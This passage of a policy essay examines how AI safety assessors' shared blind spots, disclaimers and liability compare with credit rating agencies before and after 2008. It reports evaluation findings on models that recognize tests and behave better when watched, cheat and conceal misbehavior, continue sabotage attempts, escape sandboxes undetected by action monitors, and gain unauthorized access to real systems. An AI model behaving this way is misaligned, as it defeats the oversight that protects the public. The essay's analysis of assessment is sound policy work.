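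Now suppose five developers each have a flawed model. In one case, each model has its own assessor, and the assessors' errors are independent. In the other, all five assessments share a blind spot that hides the flaw 20% of the time.

| Flawed models that pass | Separate assessors, independent errors | One shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 80% |
| One | 41% | 0% |
| Two to four | 26% | 0% |
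| All five | 0.03% | 20% |

On average one flawed model passes in either world. The difference is that with a shared blind spot the failures come together.

Whether a shared blind spot is worse depends on the harm. The criminal in the hospital case needs only one model that will help, and can try all five. At least one flawed model passes 67% of the time with separate assessors, but only 20% of the time with the shared blind spot, so on these numbers the patient is safer with the shared blind spot. But a shared blind spot is worse when the harm comes from many systems failing at once. A hospital whose AI security software malfunctions can switch to a competitor's product, unless every competitor's product has the same fault.

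Separate assessors can also learn from one another, which the table leaves out. If all five models have the same flaw, there is a 99.97% chance that at least one of five independent assessors notices it. If that assessor has to report the flaw, the other four can look again before anybody is hurt. If all the assessors use the same tests and those tests miss the flaw, they may have nothing to report until after an injury.

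### Research on algorithmic monoculture

The arithmetic so far concerns the bad luck of a flaw falling in the blind spot. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, found a harm that arises even in ordinary conditions. They modeled two employers who each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each employer can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either evaluator.

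Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that a hiring algorithm can be accurate enough that each of two employers should adopt it whatever the other does, yet the people they hire are worse on average than if both had kept their own evaluators. This holds under fairly mild conditions on how the rankings err. When both use the algorithm, the employer who hires second takes the next name on the same list, which contains the same mistakes. Its own evaluator would have ranked the remaining candidates independently.

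The theorem does not apply directly to safety assessments, because it assumes that two employers cannot hire the same person, while any number of models can pass an assessment. But the incentive it describes still applies, since each state or country that recognizes assessors may sensibly choose the most accurate one available. Together they may end up relying on a single organization when a variety of assessors would have served them better.

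Raghavan has since partly defended monoculture, with the philosopher Brian Hedden, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). They argue that the best-known objection, that a shared algorithm shuts some people out of every job, mostly fails. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, 10 go without whether employers use one algorithm or 90. They concede that the result changes when an employer hires anyone who scores above a fixed threshold, since a candidate then has more chances to clear it if the evaluators differ. Safety assessments usually pass any system that clears a fixed threshold too, which is one reason that developers can benefit from shopping for an assessor.

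Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that different evaluators are as independent in practice as they are in the models, because human evaluators share biases and algorithms often learn from overlapping data. They prefer an ensemble, a single evaluation that combines several independent ones. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, a shared ranking that averaged every employer's estimate led to the best hires. Separate rankings did almost as well, and one ordinary shared ranking did noticeably worse. They are unsure whether an ensemble is practical, since somebody has to pay for all the evaluations in it.

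The objection they find most compelling is that people in a monoculture stop exploring. When everyone sees the same results, they may settle early on the option that looks best and never find out that another was better. In their simulations, a population identified the better of two options more often when it was divided into groups that could not see one another's results. For AI, this suggests that somebody should keep trying unfamiliar tests even when the established ones seem to work.

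Market forces limit the damage in hiring because an employer can profit by finding good people whom everyone else's algorithm overlooks. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes from a related model that monoculture poses no grave risk to overall welfare in such markets. Legal reliance weakens this safeguard because a developer that commissions an unrecognized test gets no legal credit for it, and a bad result could help the patient's lawyer.

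### Shared assumptions in mortgage ratings

The credit rating agencies had separate owners, staff and models, but made much the same mistake about mortgages. The formula for two assessors also explains this mistake, because it applies to two loans as well.

Suppose each of two loans has a 10% chance of default, and an investor buys a senior claim that loses money only if both default. If defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is 1%. At a correlation of 0.5 it is 5.5%, and at full correlation it is 10%, so the senior claim is no safer than either loan. An agency that wrongly assumes independence would understate the risk by a factor of up to ten.

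CDOs repeated the process by pooling claims that were themselves backed by pools. Suppose a bank uses two of these senior claims to create a new one that loses money only if both fail. If the failures are independent, the risk is 0.01%. If they are fully correlated, the risk is still 10%, so assuming independence now understates it by a factor of 1,000. This is an extreme case, but Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009) showed that CDOs magnify errors in this way. Most of the securities could have received high ratings only if the agencies were extraordinarily confident in their estimates of default risk and of how far defaults would coincide.

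Two or three agencies had rated more than 80% of the structured finance tranches that Benmelech and Dlugosz studied. They take this as a sign that shopping for ratings explains only part of the disaster, and suggest that a main cause was reliance on statistical models that ignored how an economy-wide shock makes borrowers default together. They also note that issuers used the agencies' models to build CDOs, so any error in a model spread to many deals. This resembles training an AI system toward a known test. A banker who adjusts a deal until it passes the model will tend to find the model's weak points, perhaps without meaning to.

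A mistake in one agency's method could therefore affect a very large market. Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage-backed securities and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's preliminary staff report, *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*.

### What happens when everyone's rating falls

A monoculture does further damage when people discover the mistake, because everyone has to react at once. Under the 2001 capital rule for banks, $1 billion of AAA tranches required $16 million of capital. If an agency cut them to BBB, the requirement rose to $80 million, and the bank had to find another $64 million of capital or sell tranches. Other banks held similar tranches rated by the same agencies, so they had reason to sell at the same time, which would push prices down and add to everyone's losses.

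Private contracts contained similar triggers. The insurer American International Group (AIG) had sold credit default swaps, contracts in which it promised, for a fee, to cover losses on CDOs and other debts. Downgrades of the securities it had insured led customers to demand billions of dollars in collateral, assets held as a guarantee that AIG would pay, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Credit rating woes sent AIG spiraling*.

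AIG's own credit rating was a second trigger. An earlier downgrade had already forced it to post $1.16 billion in collateral. In a filing reproduced in ThinkAdvisor's *What AIG Said About Ratings In Its Last 10-Q* (2008), AIG estimated that a new downgrade by Moody's and S&P could let customers demand up to about $13.3 billion more, and that a downgrade of one further notch would add $1.2 billion.

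S&P cut AIG's rating on September 15, 2008, partly because AIG was less able to meet additional collateral demands, and the cut led to more of those demands. According to ProPublica, AIG had to find another $14.5 billion, and the Federal Reserve rescued it with $85 billion the next day.

The triggers sped up AIG's decline and left less time for an orderly solution, but they were not the only cause. *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015) traces the company's near-failure to two large bets on real estate, funded with money that lenders could withdraw as quickly as depositors in a bank run. One bet, made through AIG's securities lending business, lost at least $21 billion. A company with sounder investments might have survived the same downgrade.

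AI laws could create triggers of their own. Suppose developers need a certificate to sell each model, and an assessor that has certified four models discovers that its cyberattack test was faulty. If it withdraws all four certificates, every hospital and business that uses those models must find a replacement in the same week. This gives both the assessor and the regulator a reason to play down the fault. A law can reduce that temptation by allowing restricted use of the models while the assessor repeats the test, unless the danger is too serious to wait.

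### How few assessors there are, and how alike

The same few organizations recur in assessments of the most advanced models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. METR and Apollo Research both reviewed Claude Opus 4.6, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers a METR report on the newer Claude Mythos 5.2.

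With so few assessors, one developer's decision can remove a large part of the outside scrutiny of a model. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). It was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute, although AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before its release.

New assessors will struggle to catch up. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. Work done in a role without a counterpart goes unaudited. Few organizations could hire such a team, and those that could would recruit from the same small group of people.

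Nobody seems to have measured how often two AI assessors miss the same flaw, so the correlation *r* is unknown. Tools and procedures appear to be converging. AISI distributes Inspect, a free toolkit for running tests, and in June 2026 it announced that it was releasing more of the software behind its evaluations. It has also agreed to collaborate with Australia's institute on best practices, and ten members of the international network of institutes back a common guide to automated testing.

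Two assessors can use the same software, such as Inspect, to run entirely different tests. Krywko also reports that no standard exists for what makes an audit rigorous, which suggests that assessors' overall judgments still vary a good deal.

A fault in a shared tool or supplier can affect many assessments. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same evaluation partner. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

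Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the incidents. Staff came across the missing transcripts while gathering material for METR. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. If other developers had used the same supplier and search method, they could have overlooked the same problem.

### Models that recognize a test

A model that can detect when it is being tested may behave better in tests than in ordinary use. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. It can create a monoculture even among assessors who have nothing in common, because the model treats all their tests alike.

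AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on December 2, warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, summarizes the figures. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, the text a model produces as it works through a problem.

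The 96% does not show that Mythos 5.2 misbehaves when it thinks nobody is watching, because a model can wonder whether it is in a test and act the same either way. Anthropic's own audit comes closer to measuring how this awareness affects behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an automated judge found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema reasonably objects that Anthropic says little about how the choices changed, or whether they changed for better or worse.

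A small experiment suggests that a model can behave much better when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting improper shortcut, which it took in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. With the same line, the older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. peralice also found that Fable 5.2 cheated far less than Opus 5.5 on a set of recognizable traps but apparently exploited weak grading about as often elsewhere, so testing with only the traps would have made Fable 5.2 look much more honest than Opus 5.5.

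Models may also behave differently depending on who is asking. Krywko describes an August 2026 study by the nonprofit lab Transluce, which kept the tasks the same and varied the apparent identity of the user. The differences were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to be from an AI lab. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognized the person, while newer ones no longer did.

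If a model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, every assessor that relies on recognizable tests gets the same wrong answer. Their mistakes are almost perfectly correlated even if they share no staff, software or funding, so hiring a third or fourth assessor adds very little information.

Assessors are aware of the problem. Apollo Research cited evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to Ivanov on LessWrong. This was the right response, but it fits badly with a law that requires a pass or a fail. A commercial assessor will find it hard to tell a client who wants a certificate that it could not reach a conclusion.

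Several remedies are under discussion. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which a model acts as a research assistant inside a simulated AI lab. AISI also examines whether the model can distinguish an evaluation from real use. Apollo Research (2026) wants outside assessors to have access to models' internal workings, partly because a model's written reasoning may not show that it has recognized a test. Chiodo would sample what models do when they do not think they are being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling ordinary conversations does not help anticipate new problems.

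Developers can also watch models after release, usually by having one AI model review another's actions and reasoning. AISI's results suggest that this is also becoming less reliable. In the most weakly protected simulated sandbox (a restricted environment for running a model), 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempted escapes succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions. The figure for earlier models was below 15%. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

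### The case for uniform assessment

Despite these risks, legislators have good reasons to want assessments to be alike. If every assessor used its own scale, a regulator could not tell whether one model was more dangerous than another or whether models were getting safer. New York City's bias audits were often poor, but because the law made auditors calculate the same ratio, researchers could compare hundreds of published results.

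Uniform rules can also reduce shopping for lenient assessors and set a minimum level of quality. A detailed standard for bias audits, for example, could have ruled out invented data and random scores.

The strongest argument for a shared method is that a good one may prevent more mistakes than variety would catch. Suppose two assessors each miss a flaw 20% of the time, with a correlation of 0.3 because they read the same research and hire from the same few groups. Both miss it 8.8% of the time. If they adopt a better common method, each might miss the flaw only 10% of the time, while the correlation rises to 0.5. Both would then miss it 5.5% of the time, so the public would be safer even though the assessors' mistakes had become more alike. Improvements of this size are plausible in a young field with few experts.

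Hedden and Raghavan add that a single evaluation is easier to inspect and correct. When a flawed model passes, investigators know which test to examine, and fixing it improves every later assessment. If there were a dozen private methods, investigators might have to find the same fault separately in each.

Some proposals would make assessment as uniform as possible by giving it to a single body. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an advocacy group, notes in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that many proposals would certify a range of private organizations, while others would create one independent testing body or have a government body approve systems before release. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine American auditing regimes and found that public bodies do more of the work themselves where the dangers to outsiders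 are severe and the claims are costly to verify, as in aviation. For AI, they recommend that public bodies be directly involved in the most critical tests of models and that private firms do more of the rest. They estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees for this.

Some benefits of uniformity do not require identical tests. Brundage and colleagues would standardize the audit process and the structure of reports but let auditors choose specific methods. They also want audit criteria protected against gaming. A regulator could publish the dangers that a test must cover and how assessors must report the results, but keep the questions secret and replace them regularly. Developers would be less able to predict their results, which is acceptable when the alternative is a test they can train for. However, secrecy does not help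 if a model can recognize that it is being tested even when the questions are new to it.

### When a second assessor helps

Whether variety makes people safer depends heavily on what the law does when assessors disagree. The table shows results for two assessors at different levels of correlation between their errors. Each has the error rates from the earlier shopping example (20% for missing a flaw, 10% for failing a safe model), and the correlation is the same for both kinds of mistake.

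| Correlation of mistakes | Flawed model gets through: both must pass it | Flawed model gets through: either pass is enough | Safe model blocked: both must pass it | Safe model blocked: either pass is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 36% | 19% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 28% | 14.5% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |

If the law requires a model to pass both assessments, making them independent cuts the share of flawed models that get through from 20% to 4%. If one pass is enough, independence raises the share to 36%, because developers can shop for a pass. A legislator who approves more assessors to avoid a monoculture could therefore let more flawed models through.

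Existing laws that give weight to a favorable result generally require only one. Connecticut lets a developer show a jury its verification by one organization, and in the EU one notified body's certificate is enough for sale. The EU reduces the danger by making notified bodies tell one another which certificates they have refused. Under Article 45 of the AI Act, they must also share information about problems behind negative results with bodies that assess the same types of system. These bodies can then learn from one another's findings, if the information is detailed enough.

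A legislator could limit the cost of a two-pass rule by reserving it for the most dangerous capabilities, or by having a second assessor examine a random sample of models and refer any disagreement to the regulator. Neither approach works if the second assessor reruns the same tests with the same software, since the correlation would stay close to 1. The second assessor should use a different kind of evidence, such as the model's internal workings or records of its ordinary use, which is more likely to reveal a model that behaves well only in tests.

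## How assessors disclaim responsibility for their results

Assessors usually claim much less for their work than legislators do. Under the 2025 version of California's SB 813, courts would have presumed that a developer with a certificate had taken reasonable care. But UK AISI, which tests models for the British government, wrote in *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses the safety of a particular model.

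Similarly, regulators for decades treated a good credit rating as permission to hold a bond, while the rating agencies told courts that a rating was only an opinion.

### Four kinds of disclaimer

The examples in the table are sentences that the assessor in the hospital case might have put in its report or its contract.

| Kind of disclaimer | Invented example | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of scope | "We tested the March version of the model, and only for cyberattacks." | The claim itself |
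| No guarantee of safety | "This report does not mean that the model is safe." | What readers may infer from the claim |
| No third-party reliance | "Only the developer may rely on this report." | Who may complain if the claim is wrong |
| Cap on damages | "We will pay no more than our fee." | How much they can recover |

Scope limits and statements that the results are not guaranteed help readers understand the report. A no-reliance clause or a cap on damages determines who bears the loss if the report is wrong, without changing what the report means. An assessor can use the same clause whether its work was careful or careless.

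### What the tests covered

Government testers disclaim responsibility largely by limiting the scope of their assessments. In May, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI ran nine benchmarks in fields from mathematics to cybersecurity and put the model about eight months behind the best American models. The tests DeepSeek chose had suggested a gap of about two months, so the outside check was useful. But the center measured only the model's capabilities and cost, and gave no verdict on its safety. Its report might still count if a statute rewarded developers for undergoing "a government assessment".

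A joint British and American report on another Chinese model, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), was narrower still. It covers only cyber capabilities, and the testers called it preliminary in the title. CAISI, the American center, has since changed its name. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it will make voluntary agreements with developers and concentrate on demonstrable risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons.

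Assessors also limit their findings to the version they tested. When US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested OpenAI's o1 before its release, they warned that an updated version might produce different results. The assessments of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Thinking listed in Apollo Research's *Scheming research* cover a "near-final checkpoint", a copy of the model saved late in training. A law that rewards passing an assessment would normally apply the result to the product on sale.

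Apollo's recent findings are also mostly comparisons. In December 2025 it judged that GPT-5.2 was unlikely to be capable of causing catastrophic harm by scheming. For GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July, it reported only that it had found no evidence of substantially higher risk than in its baseline models. The change may have been unavoidable. In February, Apollo had found that GPT-5.3-Codex achieved near-perfect scores on its tests of sabotaging AI research, which made it harder to argue that such models were too weak to do damage.

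An assessor can reasonably report how a new model compares with its predecessor, but that comparison makes a poor pass mark. Suppose each new model is 20% riskier than the one before, and an assessor does not regard 20% as substantial. After five releases the risk is about 2.5 times what it was, and every model has received a favorable report. Apollo reduces this problem by comparing a new model with several older ones, but a statute that required only that a model be "no worse than its predecessor" would not.

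METR (2026) faced a more basic difficulty when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. METR estimates the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. The answer depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
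|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

If a law imposed extra duties on models above 50 hours, those duties would apply to GPT-5.6 Sol on the other two counts but not on the first. METR considered none of the figures robust. It relied on OpenAI's other test scores and the long-term trend in capabilities to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research. This was sensible, but a legislator who saw only the conclusion would not know how little the main test had contributed to it.

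AILuminate comes closer than any of these to a rating. MLCommons, an industry consortium, uses this benchmark to grade chatbots from Poor to Excellent on how often they give unacceptable answers to hazardous prompts. In version 1.0, released in December 2024, the middle grade, Good, means a system does about as well as a reference built from openly available models. With a trial version earlier that year, MLCommons cautioned that a good result does not show that a model is safe, only that the tests found no critical weakness. Version 1.0 scores replies to single prompts, so it could not show whether a model can work its way through a hospital's network step by step. A statute would most easily borrow the grade alone, which conveys neither the reference it is measured against nor the limits of the tests.

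### Refusing to call a model safe

UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) states that the institute's evaluations are not comprehensive and do not aim to designate any system as "safe". The American and British testers of o1 likewise told readers not to take their results as indicating whether a system is safe. UK AISI has since said it considers the science too new for independent evaluations to serve as certification.

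In one set of tests, AISI examined whether Anthropic's models would continue an attempt at sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview actively did so 7% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 3% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 never. A developer could easily present the Opus 4.7 result as certification that the model is safe. AISI advised caution because its techniques are still in development, the tests cover only some kinds of misbehavior, and models are getting better at recognizing when they are being tested.

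METR's interpretation of GPT-5.6 Sol's behavior would be even harder to convert into a pass mark. The model cheated and concealed misbehavior fairly openly, which METR found partly reassuring because it suggested OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to evade detection. Under a rule that passed models for low rates of misbehavior, that model would count as an improvement.

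In the clearest case of an assessor avoiding overclaiming, Apollo refused to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6 because of the model's evaluation awareness. *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, from gentic.news, reports that Apollo's preliminary tests had found no egregious misalignment.

The assessor in the hospital case reported that it "found no unacceptable risk". An assessor with the same evidence as Apollo could have truthfully written that.

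Even an honest favorable finding does not by itself show that the developer took reasonable care, the conclusion it would have supported under the 2025 version of SB 813. A court would first have to infer from "we found no evidence of high risk" that the risk was acceptable, and then that the developer took reasonable care. None of the findings above concerns the care a developer took toward an injured stranger.

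### Who may rely on a report, and for how much

METR has long warned the public not to rely on its work as oversight. It explained that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude was not an audit, because METR lacked the access for a proper evaluation and had neither the right nor the duty to tell outsiders what it found. No one formally expected the findings to affect whether the companies released the models.

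The arrangements have improved, but METR still told readers not to treat its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as "robust formal oversight or accountability". It gave this warning because OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the June report before METR published it, and OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information. The two sides had an informal understanding that the review was only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions because of the review.

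METR negotiated better terms for its February to March risk report on four developers. No company could veto publication, but any of them could withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information. METR also admitted that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It explained that its work depends on good relationships with them, but it stood by its conclusions.

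These warnings disclaim public reliance on the report but include facts that help the public judge it. Commercial contracts usually include no such facts. The standard terms of accounting and consulting firms commonly provide that only the client may rely on a report, and they often cap the firm's total liability at its fees. Under such a cap, an assessor that charged $2 million and carelessly missed a flaw would owe the developer at most $2 million, even if the flaw cost the developer $50 million. The patient never agreed to these terms, and whether she could sue the assessor depends on whether it owed her a duty of care.

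Assessors have a legitimate reason to want some limit on their responsibility. Langenbucher describes an "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public may expect auditors to find every error in a company's accounts, but auditors have neither the mandate nor the investigative powers to do so. The public could similarly expect an AI assessor with two weeks' access to a model to foresee every crime that anyone later commits with it.

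A limit on liability removes some of the pressure to be careful. For this reason, the SEC does not regard a public company's auditor as independent if the company has agreed to protect the auditor from liability for the auditor's own negligence. A legislature could copy that rule for AI audits.

### Separating caution from self-protection

Assessors normally give a reason for an honest caveat and drop it when the reason no longer applies. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) includes a statement about the limits of the risk that did not need METR's usual caveats. METR attributes this to the breadth of its analysis and to deeper access to the four developers than it had in previous projects. A cap on damages would not have changed with the level of access.

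Honest caveats also make a report less useful to the developer, since a customer or a jury may read them. Liability caps and no-reliance clauses do the developer little harm, and they are often in a contract that no outsider sees.

An assessor can admit scientific uncertainty and disclaim legal liability in the same passage. In its 2024 statement, UK AISI explained that safety testing is a young science with virtually no established standards, which is an honest account of its uncertainty. It also wrote that it gives feedback "without any representations or warranties as to its accuracy", which is standard legal language that would protect the institute even if its staff had simply made a mistake. This does little harm because the institute sells nothing and certifies nobody. The same words would be much harder to accept from a company whose certificate helps a developer in court.

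### Ratings as protected opinions

The rating agencies also relied on disclaimers, but their main defense in American courts was that a rating is an opinion. They argued that, under ordinary law, a forecast that turns out wrong is not a false statement of fact. They also compared themselves to financial newspapers and argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of opinions on matters of public concern.

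The comparison worked well in *Jefferson County School District v. Moody's*. In 1993 the Colorado school district hired S&P and Fitch to rate a new bond issue and left out Moody's, which it had used before. Within hours of the bonds going on sale, Moody's published an unsolicited article on its news service, giving the district's debt a negative outlook and referring to its "ongoing financial pressures". Some buyers withdrew, and the district had to offer higher interest, which it said cost $769,000. It sued, alleging among other things that Moody's had published a harmful falsehood.

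A federal appeals court ruled for Moody's in 1999 because the article's statements were too vague to prove false and the district had not identified a specific false fact behind them. The judges did not hold that every rating is immune. If Moody's had supported its outlook with an invented budget deficit, the district could have sued over the deficit.

On this reasoning, the statements that are hardest to check receive the most protection. An AI assessor that falsely reports running 40 tests has made a factual claim, but one that calls the remaining risk "very low" has mostly given an opinion. The opinion defense is strongest for overall risk judgments, which legislators most want to use.

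The defense did worse after 2008, when the plaintiffs were investors who had bought complex products because of their ratings. *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank v. Morgan Stanley* concerned Cheyne, a structured investment vehicle (SIV). An SIV is a company that borrows short-term to invest in longer-term debt, including mortgage securities. Moody's and S&P rated Cheyne's notes highly until it collapsed in 2007.

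In 2009 a federal judge in New York, Shira Scheindlin, refused to dismiss the investors' fraud claim. She reasoned that the usual First Amendment protection did not apply because the agencies had provided the ratings only to a select group of investors. She also held that an opinion can be fraudulent if the speaker does not believe it or knows it has no basis. The offering documents stated that a rating was an opinion and not a guarantee, but she found that this disclaimer did not protect the agencies from a claim that the ratings were misleading. In 2012 she allowed the fraud claim to go to trial, but the parties settled in 2013 before a jury heard it.

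The California public employees' pension fund, CalPERS, had invested $1.3 billion in Cheyne and two other SIVs, all with top ratings. It sued the agencies for negligent misrepresentation in *CalPERS v. Moody's*, so it had to show that they gave the ratings without reasonable grounds, not that they had lied. The agencies invoked a California statute that lets defendants get an early dismissal of a lawsuit over speech on a public issue unless the plaintiff shows that it will probably win.

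In 2014 a state appeals court accepted that the ratings were speech of this kind but let the lawsuit continue. Because the agencies could see what the SIVs held and investors could not, the court was willing to treat the ratings as professional opinions that a limited group of investors might justifiably rely on. S&P later settled for $125 million and Moody's for $130 million.

Neither of these cases produced a verdict that the ratings were wrong. An Australian court went further in *Bathurst Regional Council v. Local Government Financial Services*. Thirteen town councils had bought Rembrandt notes, which S&P had rated AAA. The notes used borrowed money to bet on companies' creditworthiness and could increase the bet after losses. The councils lost more than 90% of their money.

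In 2012 Justice Jayne Jagot found that S&P had been negligent and had misled the councils, because no reasonably competent agency could have given the notes that rating. S&P had taken a key assumption about market volatility from ABN Amro, the bank that created the notes, without checking it. Jagot agreed that a rating is an opinion, but held that an agency giving one also conveys that it has reasonable grounds for the opinion and has used reasonable care. S&P's disclaimers did not protect it, because it knew that investors like the councils would depend on the rating and could not check it themselves. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2014.

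Australia has no equivalent of the First Amendment, which made the case easier. Langenbucher notes that European Union legislation now makes rating agencies liable for intentional or grossly negligent misconduct.

Both lines of cases are relevant to AI assessors. A free public report by METR about a widely used model resembles the article in *Jefferson County*, and an American court would probably protect it strongly. A certificate that one developer commissions to satisfy a regulator looks more like the SIV ratings, because the assessor writes it for known readers with a known purpose. But the investors won by showing that they had relied on the ratings, and the hospital patient would struggle to do the same because they never saw the assessor's report.

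### Rule 436(g) and the standoff of 2010

American regulators had also shielded the agencies from a liability that other professionals faced. A company that sells securities to the public must file a registration statement describing them. If the statement quotes an expert, such as an accountant or an engineer, the Securities Act of 1933 requires the expert's written consent. Section 11 of the act then makes the expert liable to investors for material misstatements in that part, unless the expert proves that it investigated reasonably and had good grounds for believing what it said.

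This is nearly the reverse of the presumption in the 2025 version of SB 813, which would have required the injured person to prove that the developer had not taken reasonable care.

In 1982 the SEC adopted Rule 436(g), which exempted nationally recognized statistical rating organizations (NRSROs) from expert liability under Section 11 of the Securities Act. Issuers could quote an NRSRO's ratings in registration statements without the agency's consent. Agencies without NRSRO status were not exempt, so the rule also gave the incumbents an advantage over newcomers.

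Congress ended the exemption in the Dodd-Frank Act, on the view that rating bonds is a commercial activity and that agencies should face the same standards of liability as auditors. Events then moved quickly:

1. President Obama signed the act on July 21, 2010, and Rule 436(g) lost its force the next day.
2. Moody's, S&P and Fitch refused to let issuers name them or quote their ratings in registration statements.
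3. Companies selling ordinary bonds left the ratings out, because no rule made them include any. Issuers of asset-backed securities, which package loans such as car loans, could not do this. If a sale depended on a rating, as it usually did, SEC rules required the registration statement to disclose it.
4. Public sales of new asset-backed securities stalled. Ford's finance company, which raised money for car loans this way, postponed a deal.
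5. On July 22, the SEC's staff told Ford's finance company that they would not recommend action against issuers that omitted the ratings. The relief was to last six months, but in November the staff extended it indefinitely.

Although Congress had repealed the exemption, the agencies still avoided the liability. They went on rating the securities for a fee, and investors got the ratings from other sources.

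The agencies had some reason to refuse. Suppose an agency earned $500,000 for rating a $1 billion deal and faced a 1-in-1,000 chance of having to pay investors $500 million. The expected cost would be $500,000, its entire fee. But Section 11 would have been less severe than the agencies feared in one respect. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a company's own statements, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement under Section 11 merely because it proves wrong. Such an opinion can still mislead if the speaker omits important facts about how little they did to form it.

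The agencies had leverage because the law required their ratings, and the best evidence from the episode is the difference between the two kinds of bond. The agencies faced the same new liability for both in the same week, and refused to accept it for either. Sales of ordinary corporate bonds continued, but public sales of asset-backed securities stopped because the law still required a rating for them. Issuers could have done without an optional rating, but because this one was compulsory, the government gave in within a day.

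It is unclear what would have happened if the SEC had waited. The agencies might have consented for a higher fee, or issuers might have moved to private sales, where Section 11 does not apply. But a government that requires a private opinion can't easily hold the provider liable for it unless the government can do without the opinion for a while.

The federal FRONTIER Act would put AI regulators in a similar position, since it would require very large developers to retain a licensed assessor. The bill avoids a standoff by protecting assessors from lawsuits. If Congress removed that protection, two or three assessors could refuse to work and leave every very large developer in breach of the law. Officials would then be under pressure to waive either the liability or the assessment. They would have another choice if the statute named a public body to do the assessments in the meantime.

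### Disclaiming a legal permission

The case against these disclaimers is simplest when the assessor charges for the legal effect of its result. In the earlier example, a presumption of reasonable care was worth $20 million to the developer. Suppose an assessor charges $3 million for a pass, when the information alone would sell for $1 million. It earns the other $2 million only because courts will treat the pass as evidence of care. If its contract also says nobody may rely on the pass, it is selling the legal effect while refusing to take responsibility for the judgment behind it.

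Assessors can reply that they did not write the law. The Comptroller of the Currency based the rules of the 1930s on published rating manuals, but John Moody had not started grading railroad bonds for bank examiners. If a state attached a legal presumption to METR's published reports, it would be absurd to make METR pay for injuries as if it had sold a license. METR charges nothing and has told readers not to use the reports that way, and legislators who ignore such a warning are responsible for the result.

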